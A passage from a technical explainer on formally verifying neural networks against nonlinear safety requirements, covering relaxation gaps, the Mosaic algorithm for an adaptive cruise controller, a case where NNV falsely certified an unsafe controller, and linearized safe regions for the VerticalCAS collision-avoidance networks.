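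The exact share of test examples that satisfy the requirement is unknown, but two computations bound it. The lower bound is the share for which the verifier proves the requirement. For the upper bound, an attack searches each box for a violation, starting from 20 random points and repeatedly changing the input in the direction that increases F. The requirement fails wherever the attack succeeds, so the true share cannot exceed the share of examples that survive it. For the pendulum, whose state has only three numbers, Qin and colleagues replaced the attack with a search over a grid of 239,000 points.

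| Requirement | Radius | Gap between the two ends, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Sum of two digits | 6/255 | about 13 |
| Pendulum energy | 0.02 | 3.98 (70.00% proved, 73.98% on the grid) |
| Pendulum energy | 0.06 | 22.05 |

The gaps widen with the radius because the chords and envelopes get looser. For example, if the range of predicted velocities triples, the chord's largest error in approximating their square grows ninefold. Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities cause the wide gap for digit sums. This is plausible, since two factors that are each 54% too high give a product that is 137% too high. Results in an appendix also support it. At a radius of 2/255, the gap rises from 4.2 points for two digits to 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four.

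Some of the published figures conflict, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. For two digits, the appendix gives gaps of 4.2 and 19.9 points, while the main text gives under 1.5 and about 13 for what appears to be the same test. The pendulum figures for the larger radius are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the verifier proved 64.16% of cases at radius 0.06, and adding the gap of 22.05 points puts the grid result at 86.21%. But a larger box contains every violation in the smaller one, so the grid result cannot be higher than the 73.98% found at 0.02.

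The "exhaustive" grid search can miss violations between grid points, so 73.98% is also an upper limit on the true share, like the result of an attack.

### What the gaps leave open

An example in the gap may satisfy the requirement even though the verifier can't prove it, or it may violate the requirement at a point the attack missed. In the first case, the slack may come from relaxing the requirement or from relaxing the network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how much slack can come from relaxing the network. Its requirements were linear from the start, and it computed the best possible convex relaxation that treats each layer separately, which took more than 22 years of processor time. Attacks still needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxation could prove harmless.

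The gaps also do not measure how often a linearized requirement disagrees with the intended one. Both ends of each gap concern the same nonlinear formula, and Qin and colleagues did not test a linear version for comparison. The 13-point gap for digit sums consists of undecided cases, which could all be safe or all be unsafe.

A narrow gap also does not mean that the formula expresses what people want. Qin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.23 so that vehicles count as similar to other vehicles and animals to other animals. In their table of distances, labels within a group are at most 0.22 apart, and labels from different groups are at least 0.26 apart. But the requirement limits an *expected* distance. Suppose the classifier sees a car and assigns a probability of 82% to "cat", which is 0.28 from "automobile", and 18% to "automobile". The expected distance is 0.2296, so the classifier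 meets the requirement even though it labels the car a cat.

Lowering the threshold does not solve this. To stop an animal label at a distance of 0.26 from taking more than half the probability, the threshold must be 0.13, which would also forbid confusing an airplane with an automobile. If the intended requirement is that the classifier never mistakes a vehicle for an animal, proving the expected-distance formula can give false assurance even without linearization. The digit requirement has the same weakness, because it allows a 10% chance that the sum is off by 9.

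Some evidence suggests that such requirements are still useful. Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum networks, one with an extra penalty for breaking the energy rule. The network without the penalty was slightly more accurate over a single step, with an average error of 0.054 against 0.072. But the verifier could prove the energy requirement for only 34.53% of that network's test cases, compared with 64.16% for the penalized network. Over a simulation of 200 steps, the penalized network stayed close to the true motion and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. The simulation shows one trajectory from one pair of networks, so it is an example of the requirement's value and only a rough measure of it.

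### Splitting until the proof succeeds

Qin and colleagues solve one relaxed problem per test example and stop. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, continue where such a method would return "unknown". Their program, GenBaB, combines the network and the requirement into a single chain of calculations. If the bound on the final number is too loose, the program picks a value that enters a nonlinear function, splits that value's range in two and bounds each part again.

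A ReLU has a natural splitting point at zero, but a sine or a product has none, and the middle of the range is often a poor choice. GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance by minimizing the total area between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides, and stores them in a table. On one network built from sine functions, the share of problems it could verify rose from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, and Shi and colleagues also apply it to the physical constraints of electricity grids.

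The 2019 gaps therefore reflect what a single relaxation achieved, and a verifier that splits could narrow them. Splitting would not help with the car that the classifier calls a cat, because that output satisfies the formula. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) extends verification to networks that are themselves random and to requirements about whole families of input distributions.

Some curved conditions need no relaxation. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, define the verification problem so that it can include convex conditions on the input and output together, although their experiments concern ordinary image robustness. As in VNN-LIB, these conditions describe violations, so the unsafe set must be convex. A circular danger zone that the vehicle must not enter meets this condition. A speed limit does not, because the unsafe velocities are those outside a disk. The braking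 requirement has the same problem, since the unsafe combinations, with v² > 10d, lie on the outer side of the curve. Both requirements still need linear bounds or splitting.

### What a box costs the solver

Boxes can slow the proof down even when a requirement is entirely linear. A typical verifier computes a linear upper bound on a quantity that must stay negative, then finds the largest value of that bound. This is easy over a box because the verifier can take the upper end of each variable's range if its coefficient is positive and the lower end if it is negative. But the resulting corner of the box may lie outside the region that the requirement covers.

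This produced the bound of +23.1 for the diagonal faces of the spacecraft's octagon. Yarbrough and colleagues start from the same linear bound, but use linear programming to find that its largest value over the exact region is −0.82. The region has a hole in the middle, where the docking area is, so they divide it into four polytopes arranged like a pinwheel, solve one small linear program for each, and keep the largest result. For the faces parallel to the axes, the box already gives the exact answer.

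The Clip-and-Verify method of Zhou and colleagues is a compromise between the box and the exact region. The form that needs less computation uses each linear condition to shrink the box, but a diagonal condition may leave the box unchanged. For example, if x and y each run from 0 to 1, the condition x + y ≤ 1 still allows both variables their full range, so the box stays the same and the upper bound on x + y is still 2. The more thorough form uses the condition directly and finds the correct bound of 1. When there are several conditions, it processes them one after another, which is fast on graphics processors but approximate. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduces the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

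Yarbrough and colleagues use exact linear programs only for the final bound, where there are few to solve. They compared the simplest version of their method with Clip-and-Verify on three systems, dividing each system into regions and verifying every region separately. A *branch* here is one box that the verifier has to examine.

| System | Total branches: Clip-and-Verify → Fit-LRP | Hardest region | Time on one processor |
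|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 28 → 8 | 6 → 1 | 6.6 → 3.0 s |
| Robot arm | 303,942 → 135,290 | 36,372 → 1,853 | 9,701 → 8,253 s |
| Epidemic control | 474,538 → 38,356 | 42,543 → 909 | 6,078 → 4,178 s |

The largest reduction in branches, 47-fold, was in the hardest region of the epidemic system. Across that whole system, the number of branches fell 12-fold and the computing time fell 31%. The 47-fold figure also compares two different search programs. When Yarbrough and colleagues kept Clip-and-Verify and replaced only its final step, the hardest epidemic region needed 38,125 branches, just 10% fewer. On the robot arm, the same replacement cut the number of branches in the hardest region from 36,372 to 1,890. The benefit of using the exact region therefore depends heavily on the system and on the rest of the program.

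Loose bounds inside the solver delay a proof but don't change the requirement, and all these versions proved the same statements. For the spacecraft's diagonal faces, Clip-and-Verify started with the loose bound and completed the proof after five more branches. On the epidemic system, a version that searched the whole domain on a graphics processor completed the proof after more than 127 million branches and seven hours.

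The delay can still leave a requirement unproven in practice, because a verifier that reaches its time limit returns "unknown". This is most likely where the system only narrowly meets the requirement. In the robot arm's hardest region, the quantity that had to stay below zero came within 0.00005 of zero. An engineer who sees "unknown" can allow more time, split the problem or choose tighter bounds. These steps would not recover the permitted speeds that the octagon excludes, because the solver never receives the original disk.

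## Checking the solver's answer against the original requirement

An engineer who keeps the original formula can check a solver's counterexamples and proofs against it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) checks both for an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Their method discarded thousands of spurious counterexamples and kept the real ones. When they simplified the same requirement for a different tool, the tool approved a controller that they knew could crash.

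### From "never crash" to a condition on one output

In the model, the car in front drives at a constant speed. The car behind measures the distance p between them and the relative velocity v, which is negative while the gap is shrinking. At least every 0.1 seconds, a neural network chooses a relative acceleration a, which is positive when the car behind brakes. The intended requirement is that p never reaches zero.

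This is a closed-loop property, since a bad decision may cause a crash only several steps later. To turn it into a condition on single decisions, one first works out from which states the car can still avoid a crash. With the strongest braking, B, it takes |v|/B seconds to bring the relative velocity to zero. The average closing speed during that time is |v|/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2B). The car can stay clear only if

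p ≥ v²/(2B)

Teuber and colleagues set B to 100. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the same task in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* and give the units as metres and seconds, so B is roughly ten times the braking of a real car. This makes the distances below unrealistically short, but the geometry is the same. At 2 metres, the edge of the safe region is at v = −20, because 20²/200 = 2.

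The next step is a *control envelope*, a set of rules that permits certain actions in each state without choosing among them. Full braking is always permitted. Any other action is permitted if the car can still avoid a crash 0.1 seconds later. By then the distance is p + 0.1v + 0.005a and the relative velocity is v + 0.1a, so the condition is

p + 0.1v + 0.005a > (v + 0.1a)²/200

A car 5 metres behind and closing at 25 metres per second needs 3.1 metres to stop closing the gap, so it is still safe. If it does nothing for 0.1 seconds, it will be 2.5 metres behind but still need 3.1 metres. Solving the inequality for a shows that it must brake at more than 21.6 metres per second squared. The network can output any value above that, up to 100, which leaves room to account for comfort or fuel.

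A second condition rules out a crash that happens between two decisions. Suppose the gap is 10 centimetres, the closing speed is 4 metres per second and the network brakes at 70 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds, the calculated gap is 5 centimetres and growing, and the first condition holds. But the car needed 11.4 centimetres to stop closing the gap, so it has already hit the car in front.

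Teuber and colleagues prove that a car never crashes if its controller stays within the envelope. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that control continuously moving systems. The proof is by induction. A car that starts in the safe region and takes a permitted action is still in the region at the next decision, and the region contains no crashes.

Their framework, VerSAILLE, extends this proof to a neural network. It converts the envelope into a formula in p, v and a, and a verifier then searches the safe region for a state where the network's output violates the formula. If no such state exists, the network is safe for as long as the envelope is. The verifier only has to examine single runs of the network, because the envelope proof already covers what happens over time.

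The guarantee depends on the model, so it does not cover a front car that brakes. It also applies only while the distance is below 100 metres and the relative velocity is between −200 and 200, the ranges that Teuber and colleagues checked. A car that fell further behind could come back at 150 metres per second, which would require a gap of 112.5 metres. The formula also squares positive velocities, so it excludes some harmless states, such as a 2-metre gap that is growing by 30 metres per second. Kresse and colleagues use a version that counts only negative velocities, so it includes these states.

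Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way in *Vancomycert*, which studies a network that chooses doses of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. In their model, a dose D raises the concentration c in the blood by at most kD, where k is a constant for each patient. They prove in a theorem prover that c never exceeds its limit if every dose satisfies c + kD ≤ limit. For a given patient, this condition is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

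The direction of the error still matters there, because k contains exponentials that Sirman and colleagues have to replace with nearby fractions. A safe replacement overestimates k. Their published explanation reverses the signs of the two factors in the formula, so code that followed it would err on the unsafe side by underestimating the peak concentration, though the error would be tiny if the fractions were accurate.

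### How Mosaic works

The cruise controller's condition stays curved, since it contains v², a² and the product of v and a. Teuber and colleagues developed an algorithm called Mosaic to check such conditions with a verifier that accepts only linear ones. It has five steps:

1. Add linear bounds. Mosaic uses OVERT's method to find linear conditions that imply the curved ones or follow from them. For closing speeds up to 100, for instance, a distance of 50 metres is always enough, and for speeds up to 50, 12.5 metres is enough. Mosaic adds these facts to the requirement and keeps the curved conditions, so the meaning does not change.
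2. Split the input space. Mosaic divides the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, each with its own list of linear conditions on the output. The coarsest bounds give 20 tiles for the cruise controller. Writing out every logical combination of the linear conditions separately would give about 2,400 cases, and the verifier would explore many of the same inputs repeatedly.
3. Run a linear verifier on each tile. The verifier sees only the linear conditions that describe a violation. Leaving out the curved ones can add false violations but cannot hide a real one, so a tile without violations is safe.
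4. Collect each counterexample region. This is the polytope of inputs that share the counterexample's pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so the network is a single linear function there.
5. Test the region exactly. Mosaic puts this linear function into the original formula in place of a. What remains are polynomial inequalities in p and v, however large the network is. A general solver then determines whether any point in the region breaks the original requirement.

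Testing only the point that the verifier returns is not enough for a proof. Suppose the network brakes at exactly 20 in some region around p = 5. The envelope condition there becomes p + 0.1v + 0.1 > (v + 2)²/200. At v = −24, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 2.42, so the requirement holds. At v = −25, the left side is 2.6 and the right side is 2.645, so it fails. If the linear bounds are too strict, the verifier might return the point at v = −24. Someone who tested only that point would dismiss the reported violation as false and miss the real one at v = −25.

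Linear bounds alone would make the method incomplete, but Mosaic can discard a whole spurious region and continue. The search eventually ends with a proof or a real counterexample, because there are finitely many regions and algorithms exist that can determine whether any set of polynomial inequalities has a solution over the real numbers. In the study of aircraft networks covered in the next section, one of the proofs succeeded only because of the exact test.

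Reaching an answer can take a long time for a large network, and a time limit on the exact test can make the result "unknown" again. Teuber and colleagues allowed four seconds per test for a controller that steers an airship. They produced a complete map of *potentially* unsafe regions, 72 of which contained a concrete counterexample.

### What the exact test found

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with 128 ReLUs and one with 256. The larger one was unsafe. They checked it with no linear bounds and with three increasingly fine settings of OVERT, then retrained it and ran the checks again.

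| Linear bounds | Spurious regions discarded, larger network | Time, larger network | Time, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,658 | 228 s | 277 s |
| Setting 1 | 1,889 | 87 s | 124 s |
| Setting 2 | 5,604 | 300 s | 70 s |
| Setting 3 | 1,306 | 139 s | 102 s |

The coarsest bounds removed two thirds of the spurious regions, but the next finer setting removed almost none and took longer than using no bounds. For the retrained network, that finer setting was the fastest. Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. Finer bounds create more tiles, and each tile adds work. Their method also replaces the larger of two linear functions in OVERT's output with one linear function above both, which may undo some of the extra precision. The setting affects only the amount of computation, because the exact test decides which regions are real.

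These counts show that an engineer with only the linear verifier would face thousands of alarms and have no way to tell which ones matter. They do not give a false-alarm rate, because regions differ in size and finer tiles can cut one region into several.

About 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues simulated drives from starting points sampled in the regions they had found. One drive ended in a crash after a wrong decision at about 5 metres and −25 metres per second. Kresse and colleagues later ran 1,000 drives with a network from this study, presumably the same network, and 12.7% ended in a collision. The share of drives that fail can be much higher than the share of unsafe inputs because each drive passes through many states.

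Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with about 13% of the practice drives starting inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at distances below 8 centimetres and relative velocities between −2 and 0.1 metres per second. An emergency brake can take over there, since full braking is always within the envelope. Everywhere else in the range they checked, the proof holds for a trip of any length.

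Teuber and colleagues tried six solvers that accept nonlinear formulas directly, without linear bounds, and none could determine whether either version of the larger network was safe. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached a 12-hour limit, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. With the coarsest bounds, Mosaic took about one and a half minutes for the unsafe network and two for the retrained one. Mosaic uses Z3 for its exact tests, so Z3 can handle the curved formula, but not together with all 256 ReLUs.

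### How an unsafe controller passed

Teuber and colleagues also tried to prove the requirement with NNV, a tool that follows a network and a vehicle together over time. They asked whether the car can leave the safe region in one step from any state inside it. If it cannot, the car is safe forever. NNV needs flat-sided sets, so they had to approximate the curved region both where the step starts and where it ends. The spacecraft's speed limit poses the same difficulty, since one curve appears on both sides of the requirement.

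Enlarging the starting region failed immediately because the larger region can include states from which no controller could prevent a crash. For example, it might include a gap of 2 metres at a closing speed of 21 metres per second, when the car would need 2.2 metres to avoid a crash. The tool finds a violation from such a state even if the controller is perfect, so the check can't be used to distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

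**Shrinking the region led to false assurance.** Teuber and colleagues cut the region into strips 0.25 metres wide and left out all velocities within 5 metres per second of the edge. For the end of the step, they approximated the unsafe set from outside, which is the safe direction. With these settings, NNV "verified" the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3 metres, but it also "verified" the original network, for which they already had counterexamples.

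At 2 metres, the edge is at −20, so a margin of 5 moves the check's limit to −15 and rejects the fastest quarter of the safe approach speeds. At 3 metres, the edge is at −24.5 and the margin rejects the fastest fifth. Below 12.5 centimetres, it would reject every approach speed.

The missing states are also the ones where the network has the least room for error. Solving the envelope condition at 2 metres gives the weakest braking that keeps the car in the safe region:

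| Closing speed at 2 metres (m/s) | Braking needed (m/s²) | Included in the check? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | yes |
| 15 | 34 | yes, at the limit |
| 17 | 60 | no |
| 19 | 87 | no |
| 20 | 100 | no |

At 10 metres per second, the network could accelerate a little, but at 19 it has to use most of its braking power, so leaving out a quarter of the speeds removes much more than a quarter of the difficulty.

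A second problem would remain even if the network behaved well in every state the check included. The induction works only if each step ends in a state that the check also covers. Suppose a crude controller always brakes at 40 metres per second squared. Between 2 and 3 metres, no state that the check covers requires more than 38, so from all of them this controller stays in the safe region for one step. But a car that is 2 metres behind and closing at 15 metres per second needs 2.8 metres to stop closing the gap at this braking rate, so it crashes. After the first step, it is 0.7 metres behind and closing at 11 metres per second. This state is inside the true safe region, which at that distance extends to a closing speed of 11.8, but it is in the margin that the check leaves out.

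As with the spacecraft's octagon, one could repair the argument by using the shrunken region for both the start and the end of the step. A controller can stay inside that region because full braking never brings the car closer to the edge, measured in velocity. This would cause false alarms, however, because a network would fail the check whenever it let the car enter the margin, even if it braked hard enough afterwards.

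### What closed-loop tools can do now

Teuber and colleagues compared Mosaic with tools from a 2022 competition. They gave four of them a starting region with only 0.009% of the states that Mosaic had covered. NNV took 711 seconds of computing to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR proved nothing, although the researchers tried between 4 and 12 configurations of each tool.

Such tools usually compute a set that encloses all possible states after each step. This set can also include states the system can't reach, and that excess can grow from step to step, as it did with the boxes around the pendulum's states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to compute these enclosures with the library behind α,β-CROWN.

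Newer tools are much faster. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which can go back and split the possible states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. It proved a cruise-control requirement over 50 steps in 0.5 seconds. On the same problem, immrax took 10 seconds and CORA about 60, while CROWN-Reach was inconclusive. These times are not comparable with the 711 seconds above because the cruise-control model is different, with six state variables and its own starting region. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems in the set. None of the tools that supported the spacecraft docking problem could solve it. All these results are for a fixed number of steps.

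Kresse and colleagues show that such tools can give guarantees for unlimited time for some controllers, contrary to Sirman and colleagues' argument that compounding errors rule this out. Their controllers divide the possible states into a grid and choose one fixed action for each cell, so the tool does not have to approximate the network. The tool computes the reachable states step by step until a step adds no new ones. After that, the car can only return to states the tool has already checked, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

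On the cruise-control task that Teuber and colleagues used, this worked for all five controllers after the program corrected unsafe actions. The starting boxes covered about 96% of the safe states in which the car is approaching from less than 100 metres. The other 4% lies along the curve, where boxes do not fit. This also leaves out some of the most dangerous starting states, but the consequence is less serious than with NNV because the tool still tracks a car that starts in a box and later enters the uncovered strip. The proof is therefore valid for every drive that starts in the boxes.

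The method does not need the braking formula to be derived first. When the program was given only the condition that p < 0 means a crash, it averaged 19 seconds to correct and verify a controller, compared with 2 seconds when it was given the formula. It also verified three docking controllers under the curved speed limit that Mandal and colleagues had approximated with 400 directions, and followed them for more than 850 steps. These controllers again had one action per grid cell. For an ordinary ReLU network, an envelope with an exact test remains the better-supported way to get a guarantee without a time limit.

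### A checking procedure

Few engineers will have a control envelope and a program like Mosaic for their own requirement. Four simpler checks, which need only the original formula and the ability to run the network, would have exposed the errors above.

1. Test every counterexample with the original formula. Run the input through the network that will actually be deployed, because the solver may calculate the output slightly differently. The 2026 verification competition did this with a fixed reference program and ignored the outputs that the tools reported. Ladner and colleagues put a counterexample in a separate category if its output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001. Such a result earned points but could not refute another tool's proof. An engineer can treat these borderline cases as a sign that the network has almost no safety margin there. If the point turns out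 to be spurious, test others nearby, or the whole region if the solver can supply it.

2. Sample the space between the two requirements. For the NNV check, this is the strip of velocities within 5 metres per second of the edge. Between 2 and 3 metres, a grid with steps of 0.1 in both directions has about 560 points, which a small network can process in well under a second. One failure is enough to show that the proof does not support the intended requirement, although a clean result proves nothing about the points in between. If the approximation is on the output side, look for outputs that the linear condition accepts and the original rejects. Ordinary simulation is a poor substitute because it rarely visits these states. The airship controller flew 30,000 steps without a crash, yet Mosaic found it potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space, since the failures required unlikely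 sequences of gusts.

3. Vary the approximation. Reduce the margin or add line segments and see whether the verdict changes. At 2 metres, reducing the margin from 5 to 4 brings a closing speed of 16 metres per second into the check. The car then has to brake at 47 metres per second squared, so the controller that always brakes at 40 fails. A "safe" verdict that disappears as the approximation improves depended on the states that were missing. Changes in running time or in the number of spurious counterexamples are less informative, as the results for OVERT's three settings show.

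4. Try the method on a controller that is known to be bad. This is how the NNV result came to light. A controller that never brakes is too easy, since almost any check will reject it. A better test is one that fails only close to the edge of the safe region, like the controller that always brakes at 40. If it passes, the fault may lie in the linearized requirement or in the solver itself. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, provide a test for the solver, with 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. They trained the networks to be wrong at these points and robust elsewhere, so that the quick search that many verifiers run first would not find them. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A version of it appeared in the 2025 competition, where, as Kaulen and colleagues note, any claim to have proved one of its properties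 probably meant a bug in the tool. This benchmark tests only the solver, so the engineer needs bad controllers for the specific requirement as well.

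## Vertical collision avoidance: linearized and exact safe regions

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the third of these checks, varying the approximation, to networks that help pilots avoid collisions. They replaced the curved edges of a safety requirement with straight lines, and found that neither the length of the lines nor the side on which they erred changed the number of counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues later analysed networks of the same design with the exact curves, and found one network whose safety they could not prove with straight lines alone.

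### The system and its nine advisories

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the one airliners have carried for decades. It relies on a table, computed in advance, that contains a score for every possible advisory to the pilot in every combination of positions and speeds. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the disturbance to the pilot, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The table is too large for the computers on most aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it using much less memory.

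VerticalCAS is a simplified research version of a collision avoidance system, loosely based on an early prototype for large passenger aircraft. It only tells pilots to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real system has to cover up to 10,000 times as many states. A flaw in a VerticalCAS network is therefore not a flaw in the equipment used on aircraft.

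The system tries to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This zone has the shape of a hockey puck, 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet tall, with the pilot's own aircraft at its centre. The system can issue nine advisories:

| Advisory | Vertical speed it permits | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of Conflict | any | none |
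| Do Not Climb, Do Not Descend | zero, or away from the forbidden direction | g/4 |
| Descend, Climb | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 |
| Strengthen Descent, Strengthen Climb | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 |
| Strengthen Descent, Strengthen Climb | at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, about 32 feet per second squared. The acceleration applies until the aircraft reaches a permitted speed.

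Julian and colleagues trained nine 270-ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time τ until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The original table tends to give Clear of Conflict when a near miss is already unavoidable, so for any τ below 6 seconds the system uses the advice for τ = 6 seconds.

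### Safe and safeable advisories

"No near miss" is a closed-loop property. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had already used it to derive conditions on single advisories, similar to the cruise controller's control envelope. They call an advisory *safe* if it prevents a near miss even when the pilot follows it for the rest of the encounter.

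Suppose the pilot is in level flight and the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. An aircraft with vertical speed v and vertical acceleration a gains vt + (a/2)t² feet in t seconds, so its path is a parabola. Accelerating at g/4, the pilot's aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and from then on its minimum path is a straight line. Ten seconds after starting the climb, it is at least 211 feet higher. If a level-flying intruder is 10 seconds away, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder is less than 111 feet above the pilot's present altitude. An intruder far above is never in this advisory's safe region, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum and reach it.

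The designers of ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that this condition was too strict. The system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging, so the designers considered many violations false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

To test this for a climb advisory, one assumes the pilot follows it for a short time, which Julian and colleagues set at one second. The aircraft is then somewhere between the lowest and highest possible paths. The advisory is safeable if the strongest climb would avoid the intruder even from the lowest path, or the strongest descent would avoid it even from the highest.

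Jeannin and colleagues applied both definitions to the tables of a real ACAS X prototype and counted the states in which the table's advisory failed the test although another advisory would have passed. They found about 15 billion such states with the "safe" test and between 32 million and 899 million with the "safeable" test, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would react. Under matching assumptions, the "safeable" test flagged between 17 and 470 times fewer states.

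Even the safeable test can raise a false alarm. It requires a single follow-up advisory that works for every path the pilot might take in the first second, whereas the real system can choose the follow-up after observing which path the pilot took. Jeannin and colleagues proved that passing the test is enough for safety in their model, but not that failing it leads to a near miss.

Julian and colleagues had to add another worst-case assumption because their networks do not receive the horizontal closing speed. An intruder closing at 500 feet per second flies straight through the zone in two seconds, but the network cannot distinguish it from one that stays alongside indefinitely, so the requirement treats every intruder as if it might stay. All these approximations are made before any curve is replaced by a line.

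### Three steps to a linear query

For each advisory, the solver has to search the states where that advisory is unsafeable but another one is safeable. The network breaks the requirement if it gives the unsafeable advisory the highest score in such a state. Comparing scores is already linear, so only the input region needs approximation. By the direction rule, the safe choice is to enlarge the unsafeable region. Julian and colleagues did this in three steps:

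1. **Climb-rate bands.** The edge of the region depends on the pilot's own vertical speed, which can be anything from −100 to 100 feet per second. They divided this range into 100 bands of 2 feet per second and used the worst speed in each band to draw the edge.
2. **Straight edges.** They replaced each parabola with line segments, using chords or tangents according to which made the unsafeable region larger.
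3. **Thin slices.** They cut the region into pieces, each with a lower and an upper limit on τ, one straight line below and one above. Each slice became a separate query for Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues had developed for similar aircraft networks.

The search also leaves out states that are unsafeable for *every* advisory, since the network would fail there whatever it chose. A safe approximation of this omitted region must lie inside it. Julian and colleagues describe how they enlarged the unsafeable regions, but not how they computed the overlap between them. If they used the enlarged regions, the overlap would be too large, and the search could miss violations near its edge.

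Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours, using nine parallel threads, and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them. Julian and colleagues give this as 9.14%, but it is 9.4%. Clear of Conflict accounts for 2,605 of the counterexamples, or about two thirds. In one of them, the intruder is close in both altitude and time, and the network gives no warning although a safeable advisory exists.

### What changing the lines did

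To check whether the straight edges had affected these results, Julian and colleagues repeated the counterexample search on the network that acts after Clear of Conflict, using segments of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. For each length, they made one version that enlarged the unsafeable region and one that shrank it, keeping the number of slices the same. Each of the ten versions gave 1,476 counterexamples.

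The most informative result of this test is that the enlarged and shrunken versions gave equal totals. By the direction rule, the lines cannot have created a counterexample in the shrunken region. If each shrunken slice lies inside the corresponding enlarged one, equal totals mean that the same slices failed both times. Every slice that failed with the enlarged region would then also contain a violation of the curved requirement, at least as drawn for the worst speed in its band.

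Julian and colleagues suggest that most counterexamples lie near parts of the edge that were already straight before linearization. Once an aircraft reaches the advised speed, its minimum path is a straight line, so approximating the edge with shorter segments does not make those parts more accurate.

The errors were also small. The formula for chords and tangents, ah²/8, gives a maximum error of 4.0 feet for two-second segments at g/4 and 5.4 feet at g/3. For 0.125-second segments, the error is at most a quarter of an inch. The near-miss zone extends 100 feet above and below the aircraft, so even the longest segments moved the edge by about a twentieth of that distance.

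The climb-rate bands can shift the edge more than the straight segments do. Suppose two aircraft start with vertical speeds that differ by 2 feet per second, and both accelerate at g/4 until they climb at 25 feet per second. The difference in their altitudes grows by about 2 feet every second until they reach that speed. Starting from level flight, this takes about 3 seconds, and the difference reaches 6 feet. Starting from a descent of 100 feet per second, it takes 15.5 seconds, and the difference reaches 31 feet. A band can shift the edge by roughly 6 to 31 feet in these cases, compared with 4 to 5 feet for the longest segments. Julian and colleagues did not vary the width of the bands in this test, so the constant total of 1,476 is evidence only about the straight edges.

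Counting slices is a coarse way to measure either effect. Reluplex stops at the first counterexample in a slice, so a slice with one bad point counts as much as a slice that is bad throughout. Moving an edge changes the count only if all of a slice's violations lie between the old edge and the new one. The total also depends on how finely one cuts the region. In the main search, the same kind of network, with Clear of Conflict as the previous advisory, had 456 counterexamples, less than a third as many as in the test. Checking each counterexample against the original formulas, with its exact climb rate, would have counted the spurious ones directly, but Julian and colleagues report no such check.

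### Where two advisories meet

Some of the alarms come from the requirement itself, so perfect curves would not remove them. The regions searched for "Climb" and "Descend" touch at a single point. On one side the network must not advise a climb, and on the other it must not advise a descent. No other advisory is safeable nearby, so the network would have to switch between the two at exactly that point. A trained network only approximates the table, so its switch will usually be slightly off.

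Julian and colleagues found many counterexamples at boundaries of this kind and consider the requirement too strict there. These counterexamples violate the safeable condition, but they may not lead to near misses. Just past the meeting point, the advisory fails by a very small margin, and only under worst-case assumptions about the pilot and the intruder. Adding line segments would not help, because the regions would still meet at a point.

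The proposed condition *safeable2* covers only states where at least two advisories are safeable. Near the edge of this region, the network may choose either advisory, so it has some room to switch. The condition also excludes a strip around the unsafeable region where many of the counterexamples occur.

This would reduce the number of alarms, but it omits the states where a wrong choice matters most, because only one advisory still works there. The cruise-control check that gave false assurance had a similar gap. A guarantee would also require proof that an aircraft starting in the safeable2 region never enters the omitted strip, or that the network chooses correctly if it does. Julian and colleagues left that proof for future work.

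### The exact analysis

Teuber and colleagues applied Mosaic, which tests each possible violation against the original curved formula, to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs. They assumed that the intruder flies level. Their analysis covered every relative altitude up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and values of τ from 6 to 40 seconds.

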